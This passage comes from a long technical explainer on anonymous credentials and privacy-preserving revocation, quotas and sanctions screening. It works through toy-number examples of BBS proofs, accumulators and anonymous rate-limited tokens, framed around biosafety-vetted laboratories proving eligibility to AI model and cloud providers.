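3. It answers with 10 − 34 × 8, which leaves 41, and 6 + 20 × 8, which leaves 65.
4. The verifier checks that 8 × 26 + 41 × 31 + 65 × 11 leaves 73.

The answer 65 hides the secret, because every possible secret could produce it with some mask. It is also good evidence that the laboratory knows the secret, because anyone who could answer two different challenges with the same masks must know it. With the same masks, the challenge 9 would produce the answer 85, and the difference between the two answers, 20, reveals the secret. If a program reuses its masks on two visits, the verifier can do the same subtraction and learn the secret, so Looker and colleagues require fresh, unpredictable random numbers for every proof.

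In practice, the laboratory computes the challenge itself by hashing the values it has already fixed, so it cannot choose a convenient one. The hash also includes a random number from the provider, so nobody can record a proof and replay it later. A second proof of the same kind links D to A′ and B′.

### Proving that a licence is class 2 or above

Showing "class 3" may reveal more than the provider needs. To prove only that its class is at least 2, the laboratory makes a commitment to its class and proves that the committed number matches the one in the credential. Anyone can then subtract 2 to turn this into a commitment to "class minus 2". The laboratory proves that this difference is a small non-negative number.

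It does so by writing the difference in binary, with three digits if classes run up to 9. For class 3 the difference is 1, or 001. The laboratory commits to each digit separately, proves that each is either 0 or 1 without revealing which, and proves that together they represent the committed difference. A laboratory with class 1 would have a difference of −1, which is 100 in arithmetic mod 101. Three binary digits can't represent 100, because they only go up to 7.

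The BBS draft doesn't define such range proofs. *Certifying Hidden Paths* (2026), which applies BBS to quantum communication networks, treats complex conditions as an addition to BBS that uses standard techniques. *JWP-BBS* (Bormann, 2026) proposes a common format for such proofs. The main proof produces fresh commitments to chosen attributes, and separate proofs attach to those commitments.

The draft's normal procedure hashes each attribute before signing it. The hash of "3" is a huge, random-looking number, so a customer can't use it to prove that the class is at least 2. An issuer that wants its customers to be able to prove ranges has to sign the class as a plain number from the start.

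### Forgery and linking as games

Cryptographers define unforgeability with a game. An attacker receives the issuer's public key and may request any number of credentials on attributes of its choice. It wins if it makes a verifier accept attributes, or a statement about them, that none of those credentials supports. A scheme is unforgeable if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning.

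Blind tokens need a different rule, because the issuer doesn't know which serial numbers it signed. The attacker wins by producing one more valid token than it received. The *Anonymous credentials* primer notes that several older blind signature schemes on elliptic curves fail badly when an attacker can run many signing sessions at the same time, so Privacy Pass doesn't use them. A security proof that allowed only one session at a time would not rule out this attack.

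The unforgeability of BBS rests on the q-strong Diffie–Hellman (q-SDH) assumption. An attacker receives the points G, xG, x²G and so on up to x^qG, where q is the number of signatures issued. The assumption is that the attacker still cannot find any number e together with the point G ÷ (x + e). A security proof shows how to turn any successful method of forgery into a way to solve this problem. Neither of the 2004 papers contained one. Researchers first proved a slightly longer variant secure, and Stefano Tessaro and Chenzhi Zhu proved the original secure in 2023.

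Their proof guaranteed less security than the best known attacks suggested. For an issuer that had signed 2⁶⁴ credentials on a typical curve, it ruled out only attackers who make fewer than about 2⁶⁴ steps. Chairattana-Apirom and colleagues raised this to 2⁹⁶, which matches the best known general attack, for issuers that never make two different signatures on the same attributes. The BBS draft meets this condition by computing e from the attributes instead of picking it at random. The improvement matters for an issuer on the scale of a national identity system, but barely for a biosafety body with 400 laboratories, where both formulas give about 2¹²⁰ steps or more. The particular curve may limit security more than the proof does. Looker and colleagues put its strength at around 117 bits in one passage and closer to 126 in another.

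In the unlinkability game, the attacker is much more powerful, acting as the issuer and every provider at once. It chooses two laboratories whose credentials both satisfy the requested statement. A referee flips a coin to decide which laboratory makes the proof, and the attacker has to guess which one it was. With a BBS proof, the attacker can do no better than guessing at random, however much computing power it has.

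But the game has conditions. Both laboratories must satisfy the statement, so the guarantee is empty when only one laboratory does. It also covers only the proof itself. Looker and colleagues list what can still give a customer away:

- The header is visible at every showing. An expiry time accurate to the second would work as a serial number.
- A verifier can see how many attributes the credential has and where the revealed ones stand in the list. They recommend padding all credentials to the same length and keeping the order fixed.
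- An issuer could sign each customer's credential with a different key, so that the key itself identifies the customer. Customers need some way to confirm that they all see the same one.
- The laboratory's network address can identify it.

Even an honest issuer's public key narrows down who the credential holder could be. If each country has its own biosafety body, the key reveals the laboratory's country even when the laboratory hides that attribute. Some schemes can hide which of several issuers signed, but plain BBS doesn't.

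Timing can also reveal a customer's identity. If a laboratory fetches a blind token from the issuer and spends it a second later, the issuer and the provider may be able to link the two events by comparing timestamps.

### Salted hashes and batches of copies

Many of the digital identity documents now coming into use rely on a simpler method, salted hashes. SD-JWT, a format for signed data on the web, and the ISO standard behind mobile driving licences both use it. For each attribute, the issuer picks a long random number, the salt, and hashes it together with the attribute. The issuer then signs the list of hashes with an ordinary signature. To show its licence class, a laboratory sends the signed list plus the salt and value for that one attribute, and the verifier recomputes the hash and looks for it in the list.

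The salt is essential because "vetted" has only two possible values, so without a salt the verifier could hash both and see which one was in the list. With the salt, the other attributes stay hidden as long as the hash function is sound.

However, the list of hashes and the signature are the same at every showing, so two providers can match them. The holder also can't prove a statement such as "class 2 or above" unless the issuer put the answer in the list beforehand. Mobile driving licences handle age this way, by including ready-made answers such as "over 18".

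Batch issuance partly solves the tracing problem. The issuer signs, say, a hundred copies of the same credential, each with new salts, a new signature and a new key for the holder's device. The laboratory uses each copy once. Two providers then see unrelated numbers, as long as the issuer has rounded off dates that would differ between customers. At twenty visits a day, the hundred copies last five days. The laboratory then has to fetch more, so the issuer can estimate how busy it is. A laboratory that runs out while the issuer is offline must stop or reuse a copy.

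Batches do not protect against collusion with the issuer. The issuer made all one hundred signatures and can keep a list of who received them, so a provider can send one back and learn the customer's name. A court can also identify the customer by ordering both to produce their records. This is the main difference from BBS, where the issuer's records would not help identify the customer.

The simpler formats still have practical advantages. They use ordinary signatures, which phones and government systems already support. BBS needs curves that allow pairings, and *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) notes that everyone involved has to support them.

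### Proving statements about a document that already exists

A holder can also get unlinkability without any change by the issuer, by running the ordinary check of the document inside a zero-knowledge proof. The holder proves the statement "I know a document and a signature such that the signature is valid under this government's public key, the expiry date is later than today, and the licence class is at least 2." The document and the signature are hidden inputs to the proof.

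A programmer first rewrites the whole check, including every step of the hashing and signature verification, as a long list of additions and multiplications called a circuit. The holder's device fills in all the intermediate values and proves that each step follows from the ones before, without revealing any of those values. Each proof contains fresh randomness, so two providers cannot match proofs made from the same document, even if its signature is fixed and traceable.

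Rosenberg (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Programmable Anonymity, Moderation, and Reputation*, argues for this approach because of its flexibility. Traditional schemes often need an expert to redesign them when someone wants to prove a new kind of statement. Coconut, a well-known scheme, can handle only linear equations between attributes. With a general-purpose system, a moderately experienced programmer can write the new condition as code. Rosenberg's system, zk-creds, turns existing documents such as passports into anonymous credentials without the cooperation of the authority that issued the documents.

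This could suit AI customers who already hold a signed digital ID, although the AI company would still have to accept the proof. It helps the vaccine laboratory less, because a proof can only draw on facts the issuer signed, and a passport contains a name and a nationality but no biosafety review. If the laboratory's permit is a PDF without a digital signature, it can't be used for this kind of proof either.

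General-purpose proofs also add things that have to be trusted. Some systems, including the one Rosenberg uses, need a set-up ceremony that creates public parameters from secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could prove false statements, so the participants have to destroy them. Newer systems don't need this ceremony. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* describes one for mobile driving licences, based on techniques called Ligero and sumcheck. In either kind of system, a mistake in the circuit, such as a missing check of the expiry date, would let through mathematically valid proofs for credentials that should be rejected.

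### What a quantum computer would break

In 1994 Peter Shor published a method by which a large quantum computer could factor big numbers and solve the discrete logarithm problem. No machine big enough is publicly known. Such a machine would let an attacker forge blind RSA signatures, Camenisch–Lysyanskaya and BBS credentials, and mobile licences that carry ordinary elliptic-curve signatures. For BBS, as Looker and colleagues explain, the attacker could compute the issuer's secret key from its public key and then sign any credential.

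The hiding would survive, because a BBS proof recorded today is consistent with every credential that satisfies the statement, so no machine can work out from the proof which one was used. Looker and colleagues call this everlasting privacy. It covers only the proofs, and a thief could still read the credential file on the laboratory's own computer.

Two practical points weaken the guarantee a little. First, it assumes truly random numbers, but most software generates a long stream of numbers from a short random seed, so the hiding also depends on the generator. Second, the proof usually travels through an encrypted connection together with the laboratory's questions. If eavesdroppers record the traffic and a future computer breaks that encryption, they could read the questions, although the proof would still hide the sender's name.

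Forgery is therefore a less immediate risk than exposure. An attacker can store encrypted secrets now and decrypt them later, but can't use a forged credential until they are able to make one. An issuer could keep using BBS for some time if it can replace its keys and revoke old credentials quickly, but it is hard to know when forgery is about to become possible.

### The findings of November and December 2026

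Cryptographers hope to replace these schemes with ones that a quantum computer cannot break. Many of the replacements rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results about lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the main result as a quantum attack on "module" lattices, whose extra structure makes systems faster and more compact. The computation needed for the attack grows much more slowly with the size of the system than cryptographers had believed.

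At the sizes in use, the new attack on the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA would need vastly more computation than older attacks that are already infeasible. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, likewise concludes that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography. Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers, and some of its other results strengthen the case for lattices without the extra structure. The Review Group expects improvements to the attack soon but leaves open whether they will make real systems easier to break.

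The new attack does not affect BBS or blind RSA, which do not use lattices, but it matters for their successors. Designers of post-quantum anonymous credentials have mostly turned to structured lattices to keep proofs small, and the attack exploits this kind of lattice. Unstructured lattices now look safer, but they are less efficient, and credentials are already demanding because holders have to make a new proof each time they show one.

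On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They named no algorithm, but said the findings do not affect the US post-quantum standards, pose no immediate threat to the public and are unrelated to the lattice papers.

The statement does not establish whether BBS is broken or safe, since blind RSA, BBS and today's mobile licences all lie outside the post-quantum standards that the two companies cleared. An issuer choosing a scheme this month cannot tell from the statement whether the scheme relies on one of the weakened assumptions. Customers' privacy is much more certain. Where the hiding depends on no hardness assumption, as with Chaum's blinding and BBS proofs, no discovery about hard problems can undo it. At worst, providers must stop trusting credentials, but past users stay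 anonymous.

Replacing the signature is harder for anonymous credentials than for ordinary ones. With a salted-hash format, an issuer can switch to ML-DSA without changing anything else, though it still has to issue credentials in batches. Adding an ML-DSA signature to each BBS showing would make the holder traceable again, because the same signature would appear every time. It may be better to hide the ML-DSA signature inside a general-purpose proof that relies only on hash functions, though this would make showings larger and slower.

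Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. After that, they may be reluctant to give customers access based on an elliptic-curve credential. The Review Group recommends designing systems so that operators can replace a scheme quickly, and combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. For credential issuers, being able to replace a scheme quickly is probably more useful, together with short expiry dates.

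### What the issuer's signature leaves open

The biosafety body's signature on "vetted: yes" is cryptographically valid even if its staff never reviewed the application. A provider that accepts an anonymous proof can't go back to the customer's passport and registration papers if it has doubts, as it could in an ordinary check. It therefore has to judge the issuer as a whole, through audits or by testing it with false applications. It also needs to know how the issuer defines its terms, because a "class 2" laboratory in one country may not meet the standard for class 2 in another.

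The mathematics also cannot show who is using the secret. Bormann's format can tie a credential to a key on one device, so that a copied file is useless by itself, but people can still lend the device.

Chaum's 1985 proposal already depended on an issuer in this way. To stop people from collecting several identities, an agency would take each person's thumbprint, check that it was not already on file, and issue one "is-a-person" signature. A clerk bribed to skip the check would produce a second signature that no organisation receiving it could distinguish from a properly issued one.

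## Revoking credentials and proving absence from a sanctions list

If the biosafety body discovers that one of its clerks took a bribe, it needs a way to withdraw the signature. It can't take the file back from the customer's computer, and the signature will pass the mathematical check as long as providers trust the body's public key. The body also needs a way to withdraw a signature when a permit lapses, a laptop is stolen or ownership changes.

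An inspector can check a paper licence by looking up its serial number, but a BBS proof doesn't reveal one. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya (2002) recalled in *Dynamic Accumulators and Application to Efficient Revocation of Anonymous Credentials* that anonymous revocation had seemed impossible, because a provider that can tell eligible users from ineligible ones seems to learn something about who they are. The solution is to hide the serial number inside the credential as another attribute and have the holder prove in zero knowledge that it has not been revoked.

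Revoking a credential requires knowing which number to cancel. When a permit lapses, the issuer can find the number in the laboratory's file. A provider that notices misuse has only an anonymous proof, which doesn't contain the number. Rosenberg concludes that either the holder must ask for the revocation or someone must be able to de-anonymise a misused credential. *LinkDID* (2023), a proposed identity scheme, lets a provider report misconduct without knowing who the holder is. However, it relies on a tag that stays the same whenever the holder shows that credential, so the provider can link the visits. A provider can ban a customer from its own service without the issuer's help, but it needs other tools to do so.

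### Credentials that expire quickly

The biosafety body could sign credentials that last a week and renew them only for laboratories in good standing. Revoking one takes no extra cryptography, because the body just declines to renew it. But a laboratory that loses its permit keeps its access until the credential expires, which could take most of a week.

Camenisch and Lysyanskaya objected to daily certificates because reissuing them takes a lot of work and the issuer can't revoke anyone's certificate before the next reissue. The work matters less for a small group, since any modern computer can sign 400 credentials a night. *SoK* (2024), a survey of identity systems in which people hold their own credentials, describes a variant for larger groups that takes less work, in which the issuer regularly publishes values that holders fetch and use to revalidate expired credentials.

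The issuer can learn when a laboratory is busy from its renewals, just as it can from requests for new batches of copies. The laboratory can avoid this by renewing every Monday whether or not it has work, and all the credentials should expire at the same moment. But if the issuer's server is down on Monday, all 400 laboratories lose access at once.

### Published status lists

A status list has one bit for each credential, for example 0 for valid and 1 for revoked, and each credential includes its position in the list. IETF's *Token Status List* (2024) explains that such a list can cover thousands or millions of credentials and still be small. A list for 400 laboratories with one credential each takes 50 bytes. The current draft, *Token Status List (TSL)* by Looker, Bastian and Bormann (2026), is in the queue for publication as a proposed internet standard.

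The provider downloads the whole list, so the issuer doesn't learn which customer the provider is checking. But the provider sees the credential's position in the list and can use it like a serial number to link the customer's visits. An issuer that signs a hundred single-use copies of a credential can give each copy its own position, though it may have to change a hundred bits to revoke one customer's credential. The issuer can still identify the customer if a provider sends it a position.

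*ShadowPath* (Herbke, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) keeps the revocation list public but hides which entry is being checked. It stores the list as a tree, in which entries are hashed together in pairs, then the results are hashed in pairs, until one value, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. Each holder's wallet downloads the shared data, finds its own entry, and proves in zero knowledge that the entry belongs under the current root and doesn't mark the credential as revoked. The tree has room for 2⁵⁰ entries, so each proof covers 50 rounds of hashing. On an iPhone 13 Pro, the median time from the provider's request to its decision was 2.3 seconds. The argument that two such checks can't be linked depends on an assumption about the hash function that the paper doesn't prove.

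### Accumulators

Before 2002, a credential holder could prove that its number differed from every revoked number, but the proof took more work as the list grew. Rosenberg mentions that Intel's system for its chips still has this problem. An accumulator avoids it by compressing the set into one number.

In the RSA version, each credential's serial number is a prime. The issuer publishes

A = g^(product of the members' primes) mod N,

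where N is the product of two secret primes, as in RSA signatures, and g is a fixed public number. Let N = 253 (11 × 23) and g = 4, and suppose there are three laboratories, with the primes 3, 7 and 13. Their product is 273, and 4²⁷³ leaves a remainder of 174, so A = 174.

The vaccine laboratory has the prime 3. Its membership witness, a number that shows 3 is in the set, comes from the same calculation without the 3: w = 4^(7 × 13), which leaves a remainder of 202. Raising the witness to the laboratory's prime gives A, because 202³ leaves a remainder of 174. To forge a witness, an outsider with the prime 17 would have to find a 17th root of 174 modulo N, which is infeasible when N is hundreds of digits long and only the issuer knows its factors.

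Without revealing 3 or 202, the laboratory sends a commitment to its prime, then proves in zero knowledge that it knows a matching witness and that its signed credential contains the same prime.

Now suppose the issuer revokes the laboratory with the prime 7.

1. The issuer computes A′ = 4^(3 × 13), which leaves 25. Because it knows the factors of N, it can also get this number by taking the 7th root of 174, which takes no longer for a million members than for three.
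2. It publishes 25 as the new value and 7 as the removed prime.
3. The vaccine laboratory's old witness stops working, since 202³ still leaves 174. The laboratory finds whole numbers a and b for which 3a + 7b = 1. Here a = −2 and b = 1.
4. Its new witness is w^b × A′^a, or 202 ÷ 25², which is 108 in arithmetic mod 253. As required, 108³ leaves 25.

The update works because 202³ and 25⁷ both leave a remainder of 174. Dividing 202 by 25² and cubing the result therefore gives 25⁷ ÷ 25⁶, which is 25. The revoked laboratory can't do the same, because it would need whole numbers a and b for which 7a + 7b = 1, and the left side is always a multiple of 7. Camenisch and Lysyanskaya point out that one earlier scheme let excluded members update their data just as everyone else did.

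When a laboratory joins, the others raise their witnesses to the power of its prime. A laboratory that has been away for a month can multiply all the removed primes together and update its witness for them in one step. The work depends on how many changes it missed, and everyone downloads the same data. Herbke and colleagues warn that an observer may still notice the timing if the laboratory downloads the data just before each visit.

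An issuer can instead accumulate the revoked credentials and ask holders to prove that theirs is absent. Li, Li and Xue (2007), in *Universal Accumulators with Efficient Nonmembership Proofs*, base this proof on Bézout's identity, which guarantees that two whole numbers with no common factor have multiples that differ by exactly 1. Suppose the revoked primes are 7 and 17. Their product is 119, and the issuer publishes c = 4¹¹⁹, which leaves 36. The vaccine laboratory needs a and b for which

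119a + 3b = 1.

It finds a = 2 and b = −79. The non-membership witness is the number a together with d = g^(−b), which here is 4⁷⁹ and leaves a remainder of 223. The witness passes the test if cᵃ equals d³ × g, and here both 36² and 223³ × 4 leave 31. The laboratory with the prime 7 can't find a suitable pair, since 119a + 7b is always a multiple of 7.

It is better to accumulate the set that changes less often. In Li and colleagues' example, the list of valid users grows every hour and the list of revoked users changes once a month, so a holder would have to update its witness hourly with the first list but only monthly with the second. Mashatan and Vaudenay, in *A Fully Dynamic Universal Accumulator*, later found that the 2007 scheme has no efficient way to make a non-membership witness for a new item or one that has just left the set, such as a laboratory that the issuer has reinstated.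 They designed a scheme that can make these witnesses efficiently.

Large populations are harder to handle. Babel and Sedlmeir (2023), in *Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs*, say that one of the core limitations of RSA accumulators is that every credential needs a large integer. They prefer trees, but acknowledge that 15 MB of storage for a list of 65 million credentials may still be too much. This matters for a national identity system but not for a body with 400 laboratories. Quantum computers are a concern at any size, because they could be used to factor N, and anyone who can do that can make a working witness for a revoked credential.

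### Choosing a method

| Method | How long a revoked holder keeps access | What the issuer learns | The holder's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credential | Until it expires | When each holder renews | Renewing on time |
| Status list with visible positions | Until the provider fetches the next list | Nothing from the download, but it can name a customer from a position | Almost none |
| Accumulator or hidden lookup in a tree | Until the provider requires the new value | At most when a holder downloads updates | Following every update and making a longer proof |

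For 400 laboratories, daily renewal on a fixed schedule is probably enough. A stolen credential is the main exception, because a thief can do a lot in a day. An accumulator can cut the time a stolen credential remains usable to minutes if providers fetch the new value that often, but honest laboratories then have to update their proofs to match.

No method stops a job that is already running. If the cloud company checks a proof on the first day of a three-week training run, it won't notice a revocation on the fourth day unless it asks for another proof.

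### Absence from a list of exact identifiers

A laboratory could prove that it is not sanctioned in the same way if every company in the world had one registration number and the issuer had signed the laboratory's number as a hidden attribute. The laboratory would use the Bézout witness, with the sanctioned companies' numbers converted to primes.

A sorted list works too. Suppose it contains 412, 587 and 903. The keeper of the list signs a dated statement for each gap, such as "nothing between 587 and 903 on 1 March". The laboratory, whose number is 640, proves in zero knowledge that it has a signed gap with today's date and that its number lies inside, without revealing the number or the gap. It can use the same kind of range proof that shows a licence is class 2 or above. Company 587 can't produce a proof because no gap contains 587.

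*The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* uses a tree for its block list. The entries are values that participants create when they register, so a person either matches an entry exactly or not at all. Sanctions lists are different because governments have to include people who never registered and don't want to be found.

### Names, aliases and owners

The main US sanctions lists come from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). Their entries can include addresses, birth dates and passport numbers, but screening usually starts with a name, and people spell names in different ways. OFAC's *How does Sanctions List Search work?* (2021) explains that the office's search tool compares characters and looks for names that sound alike, such as "Smith" and "Smyth". OpenSanctions' *Tuning the matching algorithm* describes software that imitates this tool. The software compares every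 version of the customer's name with every name and alias in an entry and keeps the best score. Users can also have it lower the score for differences such as mismatched birth dates.

A high score is only a reason to look more closely, and OFAC's *Weak Aliases* describes how staff should do so. They check whether the listed name belongs to a person or a ship, and how much of it matches. Then they compare the rest of the entry with what they know about the customer, and get more information if too much is missing. OFAC labels some aliases "weak" because they would produce many false hits, and gives "Ahmed the Tall" as an example of a nickname that its review would flag. It generally doesn't expect firms to screen for weak aliases, but they can help confirm a hit triggered by something else. OFAC does not prescribe a particular screening method.

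A programmer could turn the name comparison into a circuit, and the laboratory could prove that its highest similarity score against the list is below some threshold. But an innocent laboratory whose name resembles one on the list would fail, and the circuit provides no way to request another document to resolve the doubt. The laboratory would also need a new proof whenever OFAC added a person or an alias.

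Stricter matching can instead miss listed companies, as OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019) shows. In February 2015 OFAC listed SIS, a Slovenian software company that sold apps through Apple. Apple screened its developers the same day, but its software failed to match "SIS DOO" in its own records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list, even though the address was the same in both. OFAC had also listed the owner of SIS, who was in Apple's records as an account administrator, but Apple screened only developers. Apple took two years to notice and later paid $466,912 to settle the case.

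OFAC's entry included SIS's registration and tax numbers, so an exact comparison would have found the company if Apple had collected either number. It would not have found the company that was formed several days after the listing and took over some of the apps.

US sanctions also reach companies that are not on any list. OFAC's 50 Percent Rule blocks a company if blocked persons together own 50% or more of it. Two blocked persons with 25% each are enough, even if OFAC sanctioned them under different programmes. A proof that the laboratory's own name or number is not on a list doesn't rule this out. The laboratory would have to prove facts about each of its owners and their owners, and someone would have to confirm that it had left none out.

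Ownership thresholds also differ between rules. A stake of exactly half would count under OFAC's rule but not under Anthropic's ownership rule, as RTÉ reported it. The US Commerce Department has its own rule extending export controls to affiliates of certain listed entities, but has suspended it until 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). An issuer that signs "clear" therefore needs to specify the list, the ownership rule and the date.

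### A dated statement from the issuer

Having the issuer do the screening is more practical, because it already has the names and documents and its staff can judge a near match. The issuer signs a statement such as "clear against the list of 1 March", and the laboratory proves to each provider that it holds a recent enough statement. *Privacy-Preserving On-chain Permissioning for KYC-Compliant Decentralized Applications* (Piper, Wolf and Heiss, 2025) proposes a similar division of work for financial services on a blockchain. Customers can prove time-dependent facts from a signed credential without revealing the rest of it. The design assumes that whatever the issuer signs is true.

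Suppose a holding company owns the vaccine laboratory outright. Investor A owns 30% of the holding company and investor B owns 20%. OFAC listed A last year. On 1 March the issuer finds the laboratory clear, since 30% is below the 50% threshold, and signs that date into the laboratory's credential. On 12 March OFAC lists B. A and B together own 50% of the holding company, so the sanctions now cover it and, through it, the laboratory. Nothing at the laboratory has changed, and a proof that its own number is absent from the list would still succeed.

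That afternoon the model provider begins to require a screening date of 12 March or later, and all 400 laboratories fail the check. The issuer checks its files against the new list. Most laboratories produce no match and receive a new credential within minutes. A few have a director whose name resembles a new entry, and they wait for a staff member to review it. The vaccine laboratory gets no new credential, but the provider can't tell it apart from the laboratories still waiting.

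If the provider accepted the old date for one more day, it would spare 399 laboratories an interruption but serve one under sanctions. In the Apple case, OFAC treated SIS's property as blocked from the day of the listing, so even a short grace period carries a legal risk.

The issuer also can't delete its files after issuing credentials, because rescreening requires readable names for directors and owners as long as the credential is in use. It should rescreen every laboratory after each update without waiting for requests. Otherwise, a laboratory that asked for a new date right after a provider refused it would reveal that it had just tried to use the model.

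### What happens to past use

Revoking the laboratory's credential stops future proofs with it, but doesn't delete the questions the laboratory has already asked or take back a model it has trained on rented chips.

With an accumulator, revocation doesn't expose earlier visits either, because the old proofs could have come from any credential that was valid at the time. This protects a laboratory that lost its permit over an unpaid fee. It is a serious drawback if the biosafety body discovers that a laboratory's papers were forged, because the provider can't find and review that laboratory's questions. With a visible status list, the provider can find them, because its log records the credential's position on the list next to each visit.

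### Who could abuse revocation

Anonymity makes it hard for a provider to cut off a particular critic, but the issuer knows every holder's name and can do so by revoking the critic's credential. A revoked laboratory loses access to every provider that relies on the credential, not just one. A government could order a revocation, or a rival could prompt one with a false complaint, and the providers would see only a failed proof. A corrupt issuer could also protect a favoured customer. Li and colleagues note that anyone who knows the factors of N can prove arbitrary statements, so the issuer could give a working witness to a laboratory it had publicly removed.

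An issuer and a provider working together could use revocation to identify a visitor. They could give the visitor an accumulator value from which the issuer has removed only the laboratory they suspect. If the visitor can't complete the proof, the visitor is probably from that laboratory. A holder's software can guard against this by refusing any value that isn't in a public record. The design by Herbke and colleagues does not guarantee protection against inconsistent published values or unjustified revocation.

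*Distributed Attestation Revocation in Self-Sovereign Identity* (2022) proposes spreading revocations without central infrastructure, so that clients can verify credentials independently and without censorship. This may stop a middleman from interfering with the check, but the issuer can still revoke a laboratory's credential for a bad reason. To protect against that, a laboratory needs advance notice, a right of appeal and, preferably, a credential from a second issuer that the same providers accept.

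## Limits, bans and unmasking for anonymous customers

A provider that doesn't know its customers' names can still cap how much each one uses, ban customers who misbehave, or arrange in advance for someone to be able to recover a customer's name. Each of these measures reduces the customer's privacy more than the one before.

Providers need limits on each credential even if every laboratory is honest, because thieves can copy a credential. The primer *Anonymous credentials* points out that websites usually catch stolen logins by noticing a user who appears too often or from unlikely places. That check fails when every showing of a credential looks the same, so one stolen credential without a limit could support any number of accounts.

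### Counting visits without names

An issuer could give each laboratory a fixed number of blind tokens a week. Cloudflare, a web security company, describes two drawbacks in its post *Anonymous credentials*. A customer can't safely spend the same token at two sites, because the sites could link the visits, and nobody can cancel tokens once the customer has them.

In *k-Times Anonymous Authentication*, Teranishi, Furukawa and Sako proposed a credential that works at many providers, each of which sets its own limit, k, on uses per customer. A customer who stays within the limit is anonymous to everyone, including the issuer. Anyone with the provider's log can identify a customer who exceeds it.

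Suppose a provider allows three visits. The vaccine laboratory has a secret number s, and the issuer publishes a list that pairs the laboratory's name with the point sB, where B is a fixed public point.

1. A public hash function turns the provider's name, the limit and a slot number into two points, T and U, for each of the three slots.
2. The laboratory picks a slot it hasn't used, and the provider sends a random number c.
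3. The laboratory replies with V = sT and R = s(cB + U). It adds a zero-knowledge proof that it used a registered secret and one of the three slots, without revealing which.
4. The provider stores the reply and checks whether V is already in its log.

On a fourth visit, the laboratory has to reuse a slot, so V repeats. The provider then has two values of R for the same slot and subtracts them:

R − R′ = (c − c′)sB.

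The provider divides by c − c′ to get sB, then looks up sB in the public list. It doesn't need the issuer's help or anyone's permission.

The provider must not see which slot a visitor is using. If it saw slot three, for example, it could rule out every laboratory that had visited fewer than twice before. The issuer must also add sB to the list before signing the credential. Otherwise, a laboratory could take the signature, abandon the registration and visit as often as it liked. A provider can also protect a favoured customer by deleting entries from its log.

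In this scheme, the work for each visit grows with k. *k-times Anonymous Authentication with a Constant Proving Cost* (Teranishi and Sako) removed that growth, and *Dynamic k-Times Anonymous Authentication* (Nguyen and Safavi-Naini, 2005) let each provider admit and remove its own users. The original paper also sketches conditions that span providers, such as identifying anyone who exceeds either the limit at one company or the limits at both of two others.

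The anonymity depends on a problem that a quantum computer could solve. An attacker with one could compute s from the public list, recalculate V for every slot and link every visit in an old log to a named customer. A plain BBS proof doesn't have this weakness.

### The internet drafts and their status

The same weakness ended the best-known attempt to standardise anonymous quotas. IETF's *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2025) records that the Privacy Pass working group adopted the scheme, known as ARC, on 22 October 2025. The group required a panel of cryptographers to approve the scheme before the draft could complete final review.

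Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez (2026), in *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*, describe a credential that a customer can show up to a fixed number of times, N. For each showing, the customer picks an unused counter value i below N and sends the tag

H ÷ (s + i),

where H is a point computed from the provider's name and any other context, such as the date. Reusing a counter value produces the same tag, and the provider rejects it. Another provider has a different H, so the customer gets N showings there too, and the two providers can't match the tags. A customer who tries to exceed the limit is refused but stays anonymous.

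Patton (2026) explained in *Late binding with PQ privacy* how a quantum computer could link these showings by recovering s + i from each tag. If a laboratory's secret s is 40 and it uses the counter values i = 3 and i = 7, the attacker gets 43 and 47. Real secrets are very large random numbers, so two results that close together almost certainly belong to the same customer.

Patton argued that a new scheme must already protect against future linking but can tolerate future forgery for now. Patton presented a repair that replaces the tag formula with a random polynomial and hides the customer perfectly for up to N showings. The repair lacked a full security analysis, and its computation grows in proportion to N, which makes it impractical for high limits.

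On 22 July 2026 the group stopped work on ARC because it was unable to develop "an attractive version of ARC with post-quantum unlinkability". The companion draft, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026), expired on 3 September, as did the cryptography draft.

Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) avoid this problem. In *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, Schlesinger and Katz (2026) describe a token that contains a balance and a nullifier, a one-time tag that exposes reuse. Suppose the vaccine laboratory has 100 credits and asks a question that costs 3. It reveals the nullifier and proves that its balance is at least 3. The provider checks that the nullifier is new, then signs a fresh token for the remaining 97 credits. It sees the price but not the balance or the next nullifier, so it can't recognise the laboratory by its balance. Prices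 can also vary, which suits AI models because a long request takes much more computing than a short one.

According to Patton, a quantum computer could forge these tokens but couldn't link them, because the issuer sees each nullifier only inside a commitment that hides it perfectly.

*Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026) lists access to AI models among the uses for these tokens. Under this protocol, a token becomes invalid as soon as the customer spends it, so the customer has to wait for its replacement before making another request. If a thief copies a token, only the first copy to reach the provider works, but this also prevents several researchers from sharing one token at the same time. If the connection fails before the replacement arrives, the provider may resend it, unless it has already deleted it.

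The issuer and the provider must be the same organisation, because checking an ACT token requires the issuer's private key. The biosafety body therefore couldn't issue credits to be spent at a separate AI company. Instead, the laboratory could prove to the AI company that it holds a biosafety credential and receive credits in return. The company would need a way to stop the laboratory from collecting a second allowance, such as a one-time limit of the kind Teranishi and colleagues designed.

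Both ACT drafts are individual submissions, not standards. They are dated 13 February 2026 and expire on 17 August. In *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*, Schlesinger reported that Cloudflare and Google were exploring using the tokens to limit traffic from AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf.

### A quota that reveals the cheat's secret

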